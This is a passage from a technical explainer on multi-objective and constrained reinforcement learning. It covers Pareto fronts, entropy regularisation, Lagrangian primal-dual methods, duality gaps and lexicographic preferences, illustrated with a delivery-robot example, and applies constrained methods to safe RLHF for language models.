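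| Action in $s_0$ | Action in $s_1$ | Value vector |
|---|---|---|
| $a_0$ | $a_1$ | (4, 8.5) |
| $a_0$ | $a_0$ | (6.5, 8) |
| $a_1$ | $a_0$ | (12.5, 2) |
| $a_1$ | $a_1$ | (10, 2.5) |

These are the corners of a parallelogram, and stochastic policies fill it in. The front consists of two edges that meet at (6.5, 8). Like the alley, the policy worth (10, 2.5) is dominated by some stochastic policies but by no deterministic one.

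The example also shows why an agent can get stuck. With a single objective, a policy is optimal if no change in a single state can improve it. Suppose the agent picks each action with equal probability in both states. This policy has value (8.25, 5.25), the centre of the parallelogram. Changing the probabilities in either $s_0$ or $s_1$ alone improves one objective at the expense of the other. But if the agent raises the probability of $a_0$ to 0.6 in $s_0$ and to 0.8 in $s_1$, the value becomes (8.4, 5.7), which is better on both objectives. Lu and colleagues prove that such a joint change exists for every policy that isn't optimal for any non-zero weights.

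If the agent starts in $s_1$ instead, the same joint change lowers the second objective. No small change to the equal-probability policy improves both objectives from both starting states. That policy would therefore be Pareto-optimal under a stricter test, in which a change counts as an improvement only if it lowers neither objective from any starting state. The convexity result applies to the value from a fixed starting state or distribution.

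### Why the right weights are hard to use

In the two-state example, a weight below 1/6 on the first objective selects (4, 8.5). A weight between 1/6 and 1/2 selects (6.5, 8), and a weight above 1/2 selects (12.5, 2). Every point on the front other than these three corners requires a stochastic policy, which is optimal only when the weight is exactly 1/6 or 1/2, and a randomly drawn weight will almost never equal either value.

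Setting the weight to exactly 1/2 gives little control, because every policy on the edge from (6.5, 8) to (12.5, 2) has the same weighted sum and the algorithm may return any of them. Most reinforcement learning algorithms also tend to return deterministic policies, which leaves only the corners, as probably happened with Q-learning in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*. Chebyshev scalarisation gives better control over which point is selected.

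The jumps also make training unstable. A network that takes the weights as input has to learn a function that jumps from corner to corner, and a small error in its value estimates can shift the point at which it jumps. When Lu and colleagues trained such a network on the two-state example, its estimates fluctuated around the corners and changed smoothly between two of them, where the true function jumps.

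Their remedy is to add a bonus for randomising to every entry of the reward:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{r}}(s,a) = \mathbf{r}(s,a) + \alpha f(\pi(\cdot \mid s))\,\mathbf{1}$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. The function $f$ is strongly concave, which means that a mixture of two action distributions scores more than the average of their scores, by a margin that grows with the distance between them. Lu and colleagues use entropy for $f$, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. The bonus bends the flat edges of the front outwards. Lu and colleagues prove that each set of positive weights then has exactly one best value vector, that this vector changes continuously with the weights, and that varying the weights covers the whole front of the modified problem.

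With the entropy bonus, the best policy for the robot with three routes is a softmax of each route's weighted sum divided by $\alpha$. This is what happens as the weight on speed moves from 0.49 to 0.51, scored on the original rewards:

| $\alpha$ | Weight 0.49 | Weight 0.51 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 10) | (10, 0) |
| 0.1 | (1.2, 8.8) | (8.8, 1.2) |
| 1 | (4.4, 5.3) | (5.3, 4.4) |
| 10 | (4.7, 4.7) | (4.7, 4.7) |

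At $\alpha = 1$ the jump disappears, but the robot takes the alley on about 15% of trips, so its value vector falls slightly short of the true front. At $\alpha = 10$ it chooses almost uniformly, and the weights have little effect on its choice.

Lu and colleagues built this bonus into an algorithm called CAPQL and tested it on four simulated walking and running robots, with objectives such as forward speed and low energy use. CAPQL had a higher average weighted return than the earlier methods on all four, and its results varied far less between random seeds than those of a version of Envelope Q-learning for continuous actions. On a hopping robot, raising $\alpha$ made training faster and steadier, but final performance dropped at the largest value, 0.8. The test weights were all fairly close to equal, so the experiment gives little evidence about the ends of the front.

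Kubo and colleagues object that CAPQL covers the front unevenly and that strong regularisation pulls the policy away from the original objective. Their own method penalises changes from the previous policy, and this penalty falls to zero as the policy converges, whereas CAPQL's entropy bonus is permanent. The vanishing penalty seems to be an advantage where accuracy on the original objectives matters, though CAPQL is easier to implement because it is closer to a standard algorithm.

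### Walking along the front from corner to corner

If the front is part of a polytope's surface, one can map it exactly without trying any weights after the first. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, do this for discounted problems with a known model, assuming that an episode can start in any state. They prove that every corner of the achievable set belongs to a deterministic policy. They also prove that two corners joined by an edge almost surely belong to policies that differ in just one state. ("Almost surely" means that the exceptions are a vanishingly small share of all possible transition probabilities and rewards.)

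The second result holds because an edge is straight. Gradually mixing the action probabilities of two policies moves the value vector along a straight line if the policies differ in only one state. If they differ in several, the path is curved in almost every problem. For the robot with two turns, it passed through (2.5, 2.5) on the way from (0, 10) to (10, 0).

The algorithm of Li and colleagues solves one single-objective problem to find a first corner. It then evaluates every deterministic policy that differs from that corner's policy in one state, discards the dominated ones, and works out which edges and flat faces around the corner belong to the front. It adds the corners at the other ends of these edges to a queue and repeats the procedure for each until the queue is empty. Li and colleagues prove that every corner can be reached from any other along the front's edges, so the algorithm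 finds the whole front.

Lu's example shows how the search works. Its episodes always start in $s_0$, but the agent still visits both states. A weight of 0.3 on the first objective gives the corner (6.5, 8). Changing the action in $s_0$ gives (12.5, 2), and changing it in $s_1$ gives (4, 8.5). The edges to both points slope downwards, and the rest of the parallelogram lies below them, so both edges are on the front. The only other neighbour of each new corner is (10, 2.5), and the edges to it are on the underside of the parallelogram, so the search ends after visiting three corners.

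With three or more objectives, the algorithm needs more than the corners. It has to check edges and faces separately, because a corner can belong to the front through a single edge even when none of the flat faces around it do. Li and colleagues tested the algorithm on problems with three objectives, five or eight states and five to seven actions, and it found the complete front in every test. The largest problem has $7^8$, or about 5.8 million, deterministic policies, but each policy has only 48 neighbours. The comparison method examines every deterministic policy, and its running time grew exponentially with the number of actions. These problems are tiny, however, and the algorithm needs a complete table of transitions and rewards.

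Luo and Pappas show that few policies are necessary to reach any given point. With $K$ objectives, a mixture of at most $K$ deterministic policies reaches any point on the front, and a point on an edge requires randomising in only one state. They also give the probabilities in closed form. To land a fraction $b$ of the way from policy 2 to policy 1, the agent should follow policy 1 in the state where they differ with probability

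$$\frac{b\,\nu_1}{b\,\nu_1 + (1-b)\,\nu_2}$$

where $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ are the long-run shares of time that the two policies spend in that state. If policy 1 is there 60% of the time and policy 2 only 20%, reaching the midpoint takes a probability of 0.75 rather than 0.5.

### When the policy must be deterministic

If only deterministic policies are allowed, the first premise fails, because the average of two deterministic policies' occupancy measures is usually the occupancy measure of a stochastic policy. The achievable set shrinks to isolated points, and the alley is Pareto-optimal again, but no choice of weights selects it.

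Memory can fill some of the gaps. The survey gives a version of the package problem with a third action, worth (1, 1). If the agent must always repeat the same action, (1, 1) is Pareto-optimal. If it can alternate between the other two actions, alternating dominates (1, 1) whenever the discount factor is above 0.5. With a lower discount factor, the first reward counts for too much, and alternating no longer dominates (1, 1). An agent that makes only one decision, like the robot choosing a route, cannot alternate.

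### When every episode counts

The convexity result describes average returns, so it serves the commuter with relaxed hours but not the one who pays a fine for each late arrival. If $u$ is the utility function and $\mathbf{G}$ the return vector of one episode, the criteria of these two commuters are

$$u(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}]) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}[u(\mathbf{G})].$$

The first is the utility of the average return, and the second is the average utility of the returns. When $u$ is concave, as it is for someone who prefers balanced outcomes, the second is at most the first by Jensen's inequality.

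*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) illustrates the difference with a taxi that serves two neighbourhoods, A and B. The taxi starts in A and has three time steps before it must recharge. Each ride takes one step and earns 1 for its neighbourhood, while driving between the two takes one step and earns nothing. The best totals for A and B are (3, 0) if the taxi stays in A, (0, 2) if it moves to B at once, and (1, 1) if it serves A, drives over and serves B. Suppose fairness matters, and the utility is the square root of the product of the two totals.

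| Plan | Average return | Utility of the average | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | (3, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Move to B at once | (0, 2) | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss between these two | (1.5, 1) | 1.22 | 0 |
| One ride in each | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

The coin toss dominates the balanced plan on average returns, but every episode of the coin toss leaves one neighbourhood without a taxi and has a utility of 0. The achievable set is still convex, but it no longer contains the information the owner needs, because plans with similar value vectors can have very different utilities.

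Stationary policies also stop being enough. To earn (1, 1), the taxi must serve a ride the first time it chooses in A and leave the second time. If it looks only at the neighbourhood it is in, the best it can do is toss a coin in A at each step, which produces the balanced outcome in a quarter of episodes, for an average utility of 0.25. Peng and colleagues therefore make the value of a state depend on the reward $\mathbf{G}$ collected so far and the number of steps $t$ remaining out of $T$:

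$$V^*(s, \mathbf{G}, t) = \max_a \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[V^*\left(s',\, \mathbf{G} + \gamma^{T-t}\,\mathbf{r}(s,a),\, t-1\right)\right]$$

When no steps remain, the value is $u(\mathbf{G})$. For the taxi in A with (1, 0) collected and two steps left, leaving gives a final utility of 1 and staying gives 0. Their algorithm rounds the collected reward to a grid to keep the table finite. For smooth utilities and a fixed number of objectives, they prove that it comes close to the optimum and that its running time does not grow exponentially with the number of states.

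Ding and colleagues explain that when the objective is the utility of the average and the environment is random, the right action in one episode can depend on how the policy performs in other episodes, because all of them enter the same average. Q-learning chooses each action using information about the current state, so it can settle on the wrong policy even if it accounts for the rewards the agent expects to have collected so far.

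### When the agent can't tell states apart

Convexity also depends on the agent being able to use a different action distribution in every state. The robot with two turns loses this ability if it has no memory and all the junctions look identical to its camera. It must then turn left with the same probability $p$ at each junction, so its value vector is $(10p^2,\, 10(1-p)^2)$. As $p$ varies, this traces a curve that bends towards the origin, from (0, 10) through (2.5, 2.5) to (10, 0). Every point on the curve is Pareto-optimal among the policies the robot can use, but any weighted sum is highest at one of the two ends. A robot that remembers its first turn could choose that turn with equal probability and then repeat it, which would reach (5, 5).

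*The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) analyses this situation in general. A POMDP is a Markov decision process in which the agent sees only partial information about the state. Linear inequalities are enough to describe the possible visit frequencies when the agent has full information, but if it has partial information and no memory, we need polynomial inequalities, which allow curved boundaries like the robot's. *Solving infinite-horizon POMDPs with memoryless stochastic policies in state-action space* (2022) therefore treats the search for the best policy as maximising a linear function under polynomial constraints.

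A neural network of fixed size can represent only some of the possible policies, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover deep reinforcement learning either. How much this matters presumably depends on the network and the task.

### A convex set does not make the search convex

The robot with two turns also shows that expected return can be non-concave in the policy's parameters even when the achievable set is convex. Suppose the robot can see every junction clearly and turns left at each with probability $p$. Its expected speed is $10p^2$, which is 2.5 at $p = 0.5$, whereas a concave function with the same endpoints would be at least 5 there. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves that putting the parameters through a softmax doesn't remove the problem, so the standard guarantees of convex optimisation don't apply.

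An objective that is concave in the state distribution may not be concave in the policy. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2018) considers an agent that tries to visit all states as evenly as possible, as measured by the entropy of its state distribution. Entropy is concave and the set of possible state distributions is convex, but the state distribution is not a linear function of the policy, so the objective is not concave in the policy.

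Convexity therefore guarantees that suitable weights exist for every point on the front, but not that gradient ascent on the weighted sum will find the matching policy. If the model is known and the number of states is modest, one can avoid this problem by optimising over occupancy measures, because maximising a weighted sum is then a linear programme with one unknown per state-action pair. This method is impractical for a robot that steers by camera images, because there are far too many states.

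## Constrained policies and Lagrange multipliers

Even when suitable weights exist, an owner who needs an average safety of at least 4 can't work them out from that requirement alone, because they also depend on every route the robot could take. It is simpler to state the requirement directly and maximise speed among the policies that meet it.

A constrained MDP has this form. One expected return is the objective, and each of the others has a limit:

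$$\max_\pi V_0^\pi \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_i^\pi \ge c_i \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, m$$

An upper limit on a quantity such as fuel used fits the same form with the sign reversed. Constraints are attractive because each limit is in its own units, so nobody has to decide how much speed a unit of safety is worth. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) point out in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that tuning weights can be as hard as solving the learning problem itself.

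Limits can be impossible to meet, whereas a weighted sum always has a best policy. For example, no policy gives the robot a safety of 11. The robot also gets no credit for exceeding a limit, even when doing so would barely lower its performance on other objectives.

### The Lagrangian and the primal-dual loop

Most methods for constrained MDPs bring the weights back in but let the algorithm choose them. They start from the Lagrangian:

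$$L(\pi, \lambda) = V_0^\pi - \lambda_1\,(c_1 - V_1^\pi) - \dots - \lambda_m\,(c_m - V_m^\pi)$$

Each Lagrange multiplier $\lambda_i \ge 0$ is the penalty per unit of shortfall on limit $i$. The limits $c_i$ are constants, so maximising the Lagrangian with the multipliers fixed is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward $r_0 + \sum_i \lambda_i r_i$.

The dual function $d(\lambda) = \max_\pi L(\pi, \lambda)$ is the highest score any policy can reach for given nonnegative multipliers $\lambda$. It is never below the constrained optimum $P^*$. A policy that meets every limit incurs no penalty, so the best such policy scores at least $P^*$ for any $\lambda$, and the maximum over all policies is at least as high. The dual problem is to find the multipliers that minimize this upper bound. If the minimum is $D^*$, the duality gap is $D^* - P^*$.

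The dual problem has only one unknown per constraint. It is convex even when the original problem is not, because $d$ is a maximum of functions that are linear in the multipliers.

For the robot with a safety limit of 4, the road scores $10 - 4\lambda$, the alley scores 4 at any price, and the park scores $6\lambda$. The dual function is therefore

$$d(\lambda) = \max(10 - 4\lambda,\; 4,\; 6\lambda).$$

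It is lowest at $\lambda = 1$, where the road and the park both score 6. If the robot may randomise, taking the road 60% of the time and the park 40% gives (6, 4), which meets the limit and attains the bound, so the gap is zero. If the robot must commit to one route, its best choice is the alley, with a speed of 4, so the gap is 2.

A learner doesn't know the dual function in advance, so it finds the prices by repeated correction. It improves the policy at the current prices, measures how far each limit is from being met, and updates

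$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda_i - \eta\,(V_i^\pi - c_i)\right),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. The price of a violated limit rises, and the price of a limit with room to spare falls. The policy is the "primal" variable and the prices are the "dual" ones, so this is a primal-dual method. With $\eta = 0.1$ and a price that starts at 0, the robot goes through these rounds:

| Round | Price | Best route | Safety minus 4 | Next price |
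|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | road | −4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | road | −4 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.8 | road | −4 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.2 | park | +6 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.6 | road | −4 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 1.0 | road (tied with park) | −4 | 1.4 |
| 7 | 1.4 | park | +6 | 0.8 |

The multiplier then returns to its value in round 3, and the last five rounds repeat forever. The robot never settles on a route, but each cycle contains three road trips and two park trips, which is exactly the optimal mixture.

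When the policy is a neural network, finding the best one in every round would take too long. Practical algorithms usually take one or a few policy-gradient steps and then adjust the Lagrange multipliers, which they change more slowly than the policy.

### Why the duality gap is zero

Paternain and colleagues prove that the duality gap is zero for any constrained MDP with bounded rewards, provided that some policy stays strictly within every limit and the agent can use any stochastic policy. The requirement on the limits is called Slater's condition, and the park satisfies it here. The result is not obvious, because expected return is generally not concave in the policy, and non-concave problems often have a gap.

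The proof uses $P(\xi)$, the best value of the objective when each limit changes from $c_i$ to $c_i + \xi_i$. By a standard theorem of convex analysis, the duality gap is zero if Slater's condition holds and $P$ is concave. To prove concavity, take the best policies for two sets of limits. Occupancy measures form a convex set, so some policy has the average of the two policies' returns on every objective. This policy meets the average of the two sets of limits, so the best value at those limits is at least the average of the two best values.

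With a coin, the robot's best speed for a safety limit $s$ between 0 and 10 is $10 - s$. This line is concave, and the multiplier is 1 because each extra unit of safety lowers the best speed by one unit. Without a coin, the best speed is 10 at a limit of 0, 4 for limits above 0 and up to 4, and 0 for limits above 4 and up to 10. The dual optimum lies on the smallest concave function above this staircase. At a limit of 4, that function is 6, while the staircase is 4.

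A neural network can't represent every policy, and the price of using one depends on how closely it can imitate the policies it leaves out. Suppose that for any policy, some setting of the network's parameters comes within a total difference of $\epsilon$ in action probabilities in every state. Paternain and colleagues prove that the dual optimum with the network, $D_\theta^*$, then satisfies

$$P^* - \left(B_0 + \|\lambda_\epsilon^*\|_1 B\right)\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} \;\le\; D_\theta^* \;\le\; P^*.$$

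Here $B_0$ and $B$ bound the size of the objective's reward and the constrained rewards, and $\|\lambda_\epsilon^*\|_1$ is the sum of the optimal Lagrange multipliers for slightly stricter limits. The loss is proportional to $\epsilon$, but a discount factor of 0.99 multiplies it by 100, and tight limits with large multipliers increase it further.

The experiment uses a grid on which an agent must cross one of two bridges to reach a goal. The shorter route crosses an unsafe bridge, which the agent must avoid with 99% probability. When the inner step found the best path exactly with Dijkstra's algorithm, the duality gap practically vanished. When the inner step was a single policy-gradient update, the gap shrank more slowly and only to the neighbourhood of zero. The agent learned to take the safe bridge in both cases. Grouping grid squares, so that the policy had to act the same way throughout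 each group, widened the gap. With very coarse groups, the agent could not learn a successful policy.

The loss can be large, as it is for the robot whose camera can't distinguish the junctions. To keep its safety at 4, the robot can turn left with a probability of at most about 0.37 at each junction, which limits its speed to 1.35. The dual bound is still 6, because always turning left and always turning right remain available, so the gap is about 4.65.

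Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that many networks output only the mean of an action distribution, and sometimes its variance, so they may be far from able to approximate every policy. Their convergence proof also assumes that the learner nearly maximizes the Lagrangian for each setting of the multipliers. This maximization is as non-convex as any other reinforcement learning problem.

### Recovering a policy from the prices

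Knowing the right multiplier doesn't determine what the robot should do, just as knowing the right weights didn't. At $\lambda = 1$ the road, the park and every mixture of them tie, but the road falls short of the limit by 4, the park overshoots it by 6, and only the 60:40 mixture is optimal.

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) argue in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that ties between policies that maximise the Lagrangian are common. An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, but a constrained one often has only stochastic ones. Those stochastic policies also maximise the Lagrangian at the optimal multipliers. Since maximising the Lagrangian with fixed multipliers is an ordinary MDP, some deterministic policy must maximise it equally well.

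In one published example, an agent patrols two regions from a base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base, but it can't stay at the base for more than one step at a time. The optimal policy chooses between the two available moves with equal probability, so the agent spends a third of its time in each place. In the Lagrangian, the base gives a reward of 1 and each region gives a reward equal to its multiplier. If both multipliers are below 1, the highest-scoring policy spends half its time at the base, which leaves too little time for the regions. If one multiplier is above 1 and higher than the other, the agent stays in that region forever. If both are exactly 1, every policy scores the same, so the multipliers don't determine which one to choose. Constrained objectives can also violate the axioms that a preference must satisfy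 for a single reward to express it.

One remedy is to keep every policy the primal-dual loop produced and draw one at random. The average over the robot's cycle is the right mixture, and the standard guarantees for primal-dual methods apply to such averages. But storing every version of a large network takes a lot of memory, and averaging the networks' parameters is not the same as averaging their policies.

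Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead make the multipliers part of the state. During training, the algorithm samples many values of the multipliers and trains one policy, $\pi(a \mid s, \lambda)$, to maximise the Lagrangian for each. After training, the agent keeps updating the multipliers from the rewards it collects and acts on their current values. Each multiplier therefore tracks how far the agent has fallen behind on a constraint. For the robot, the table of rounds becomes a delivery schedule. The robot takes the road until the accumulated shortfall in safety pushes the multiplier above 1, then takes the park, and so on, averaging a speed of 6 and a safety of 4.

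They prove that the long-run averages meet the limits with probability 1, and that the expected average of the objective is within $\eta B^2/2$ of the optimum, where $B$ bounds the difference between a single reward and its limit. The guarantee about the limits holds for each run, which is stronger than a limit on the expectation. But it covers only long-run averages, so it doesn't apply to a robot that makes a single delivery.

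In a larger test, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions of a square. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements. On the simpler patrol problem, an ordinary primal-dual method also switched between policies, but it had to relearn each one after the multiplier changed. In one case the policy took about 8,000 iterations to switch after the multiplier passed 1. The multiplier kept rising in the meantime, which made the temporary violations larger.

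A third remedy is to remove the ties. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds an entropy bonus to the objective, as CAPQL does for weighted sums, so that each set of multipliers has exactly one best policy. With a bonus of strength 1 and a multiplier of about 0.96, the robot's best policy takes the road on 56% of trips, the alley on 6% and the park on 37%. Its safety is exactly 4 and its speed is 5.87, so the owner gets a single policy to deploy but loses 0.13 in speed. A weaker bonus loses less speed but makes the policy more sensitive to small errors in the multiplier.

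The algorithm also pulls the multipliers towards zero and alternates one policy update with one multiplier update. For problems with finitely many states and actions, the number of policy-gradient evaluations needed to reach an error of $\varepsilon$ grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^{3.5}$. Solving the policy problem accurately before every multiplier update reduces this to $1/\varepsilon^2$, but adds an inner loop. Unlike many earlier guarantees for the final policy, these don't require every state to be a possible starting state.

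### Deterministic policies in continuous problems

A deterministic policy avoids the objections to randomising, but in problems with finitely many states and actions it can be worse than the best stochastic policy, as taking the alley is in the robot example. Finding the best deterministic policy in such problems is also NP-complete. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (Rozada, Ding and colleagues, 2024) shows that deterministic policies can produce every value vector that stochastic policies can when states and actions are continuous and no single state ever has positive probability, either at the start or after a transition. The achievable set is then convex, and the duality gap is zero if some deterministic policy meets the limit with a margin.

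Roughly, variation in the state can replace the coin. Suppose the robot weighs each parcel precisely, and the weight doesn't affect speed or safety. The robot could take the road for the lightest 60% of parcels and the park for the rest. This rule is deterministic, and its value vector is (6, 4). Physical systems usually have some continuous noise, so Rozada and colleagues consider the condition mild.

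The proof that their algorithm converges needs a further assumption, that a regularised estimate of each action's value is concave in the action.

### What a limit on an average permits

The robot's optimal mixture has a safety of 0 on 60% of its deliveries, but it meets the limit because the limit applies to average safety. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes this formulation's popularity partly to convenience, since the constraint has the same structure as the expected return and existing theory applies to it.

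There are stricter alternatives. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) requires the whole trajectory to stay within a safe set with at least a given probability, and treats the limit on an average as a more lenient version. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) considers limits that must hold with probability 1, either on the total cost of an episode or at every step. The robot's best policy changes with the requirement:

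| Requirement | Best policy | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Average safety of at least 4 | road 60%, park 40% | 6 |
| Safety of at least 4 on 90% of deliveries | road 10%, alley 90% | 4.6 |
| Safety of at least 4 on every delivery | alley | 4 |

*Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that its Lagrangian algorithm does not ensure safety until it converges. For instance, the robot makes every trip by road in its first three rounds. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires every policy that the agent runs during learning to meet the limit. The limit applies to expected cost, so individual episodes can still exceed it.

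### Language models with limits

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to score well on a reward model, which is itself trained on people's choices between pairs of replies. Safe RLHF, a method due to Dai and colleagues, adds a second model that scores harm and limits its average:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le c_{\max}$$

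Here $r$ and $c$ score the helpfulness and harm of reply $y$ to prompt $x$. The KL term measures how far the model's distribution over replies has moved from that of the original model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. This term removes ties, much as an entropy bonus does, so the best policy for a fixed multiplier $\lambda$ is unique. It multiplies each reply's original probability by a factor proportional to $\exp((r - \lambda c)/\beta)$.

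Training can still oscillate. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) demonstrates this with a model that has two possible replies. The first earns a reward of 1 and the second 0, and the model may give the first at most 30% of the time. The model starts at exactly 30%, which is already optimal, yet ordinary primal-dual updates oscillate around the solution without converging. The paper's "optimistic" method corrects each multiplier update with a prediction of the next gradient, replacing the current gradient $g_t$ with $2g_t - g_{t-1}$, which damps the oscillation.

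Li and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 27,000 prompts. The optimistic version met the safety limit with competitive reward, while the ordinary version ended up less safe. They deliberately chose large step sizes that destabilise the ordinary method, so the comparison tests robustness to poor settings and doesn't establish how much the correction helps a well-tuned run.

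Because the best policy for each value of the multiplier $\lambda$ has an explicit formula, one can also apply the constraint without training the language model further. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model frozen and estimates a single $\lambda$ from a small set of prompts. Expected harm never rises as $\lambda$ increases, so a binary search finds the right value. The model then generates several replies to each prompt and returns the one with the highest $r - \lambda c$.

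For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the calibrated Lagrange multiplier was 0.6. Lower values violated the limit, and higher ones reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. On 1,024 test prompts, with separate models scoring helpfulness and harm, this method was more helpful than SafeDPO, which retrains the model, and about as harmless. Safe RLHF had the best trade-off overall. When GPT-4o-mini scored the responses, changing the multiplier made little difference. Its ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate models, so they probably measured something closer to overall quality.

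Limits are also useful for requirements other than safety. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) trains models on grade-school mathematics problems, with correctness, correct formatting and whole-number answers as constraints and brevity as the objective. With this method, a 3-billion-parameter model answered 80.2% of problems correctly and a 7-billion-parameter model 88.7%, compared with 77.0% and 76.8% under GDPO, a method that combines the scores into one. *Faithful GRPO* (2026) constrains a model that reasons about images to keep its reasoning consistent and grounded in the picture. If these qualities were extra rewards, gains in accuracy could offset losses in them.

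Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, work directly from people's choices between replies, without a reward model. Their algorithm, MOPO, maximises one kind of preference and sets limits on the rest. It applies each limit to a pessimistic estimate, because a policy that only just meets a limit on a finite dataset may break it in use. With a 1.3-billion-parameter model, it compared as follows with training for helpfulness alone and with Rewards-in-Context (RiC), a method that puts the desired rewards in the prompt:

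| Method | Helpful | Humorous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness alone | 0.76 | −0.42 | −0.23 |
| MOPO | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| RiC | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.20 |

MOPO was clearly better than RiC on two objectives and slightly worse on the third. It periodically resets its limits to a fraction of what a recent version of the model achieved. This is practical when nobody knows what limits are feasible, but it gives up the main attraction of a constrained MDP, which is that someone fixes the requirement in advance.

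Even when the requirement is fixed, the trained model may not meet it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a test after training that checks whether an upper confidence bound on the model's cost is within the limit. This guards against an average that looks acceptable only because of a lucky sample, but a model with an acceptable average can still give rare, very harmful replies. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) therefore constrains the whole distribution of costs, and reports competitive helpfulness and greater robustness to safety violations than Safe RLHF.

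## Lexicographic preferences and whether a single reward can express them

Every limit needs a number, and an owner may not know what number to choose. It is often easier to say that safety comes first and speed second. This is called a lexicographic preference because it works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only between words that share the first.

### Strict, thresholded and slack orders

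Number the objectives from most to least important. In the strict order, the first objective on which two policies differ decides between them:

$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi'} \succ_{\text{lex}} \mathbf{V}^{\pi} \iff V_k^{\pi'} > V_k^{\pi} \text{ for some } k, \text{ and } V_i^{\pi'} = V_i^{\pi} \text{ for all } i < k$$

With safety first, the robot takes the park. Speed plays no part, because no two of the three routes tie on safety.

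A thresholded order counts a higher objective only up to a set level $c_i$, so it compares $\min(V_i, c_i)$ instead of $V_i$ for every objective except the last. With safety counted up to 4, the routes look like this:

| Route | Safety | Safety counted up to 4 | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Alley | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Park | 10 | 4 | 0 |

The alley and the park now tie on safety, so the alley ranks first because it is faster. The thresholded order gives the same answer as the constrained problem whenever some policy meets the safety limit. If the limit is 11, no policy meets it, so the constrained problem has no solution, but the thresholded order still ranks the park first.

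Slack is a permitted loss from the best attainable value. The robot finds the highest safety available, which is 10, keeps every route within the slack, and takes the fastest of those. With a slack of 6 it takes the alley, and with a slack of 5 it takes the park. Unlike a fixed threshold, the cutoff set by slack depends on which other routes are available. If the city opened a very slow route with a safety of 12, a slack of 6 would rule out the alley, but a threshold of 4 would still allow it.

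Slack is measured from the best policy. If it were instead a tolerance between pairs of policies, preferences could be circular. Suppose the robot treated any two routes within 6 points of each other on safety as tied and chose the faster one. It would prefer the alley to the park and the road to the alley. But the park is 10 points safer than the road, so it would also prefer the park to the road.

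### Expected utility without continuity

Economists have a standard account of when a preference amounts to maximising the expected value of one number. It concerns lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes, such as a coin toss between road and park. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a preference has this form exactly when it satisfies four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other.
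- Transitivity: if $p$ is at least as good as $q$, and $q$ as $r$, then $p$ is at least as good as $r$.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if $p$ is at least as good as $q$, and $q$ as $r$, then some mixture of $p$ and $r$ is exactly as good as $q$.

Strict priority violates continuity. Safety-first ranks the park above the alley and the alley above the road, so continuity requires some mixture of park and road to be exactly as good as the alley. If the robot takes the park less than 40% of the time, the mixture is less safe than the alley and therefore worse. At 40% the mixture is worth (6, 4), which ties on safety and is faster, so it is better. Above 40% it is safer and therefore also better, so no mixture is exactly as good as the alley.

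Hausner showed in 1954 that a preference satisfies the three axioms other than continuity exactly when it maximises a vector of expected utilities, compared lexicographically. Within expected utility theory, dropping continuity therefore adds only lexicographic orders. Adding any multiple of a higher-priority entry to a lower-priority one doesn't change the preference, since the lower entry matters only when the higher ones tie.

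Hausner's theorem doesn't fix the length of the vector. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, give a simple condition under which it has two entries. They suppose that there is one kind of critically unsafe outcome, $o^\dagger$, and add an axiom they call Safety First. For any lotteries $p$ and $q$ over safe outcomes, and any $\varepsilon > 0$,

$$\varepsilon\, o^\dagger + (1-\varepsilon)\,p \;\prec\; q.$$

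In words, any chance of the unsafe outcome, however small, makes a lottery worse than every safe one. If preferences among the safe lotteries satisfy all four axioms, the utility of an outcome $o$ (with safety now written first) is

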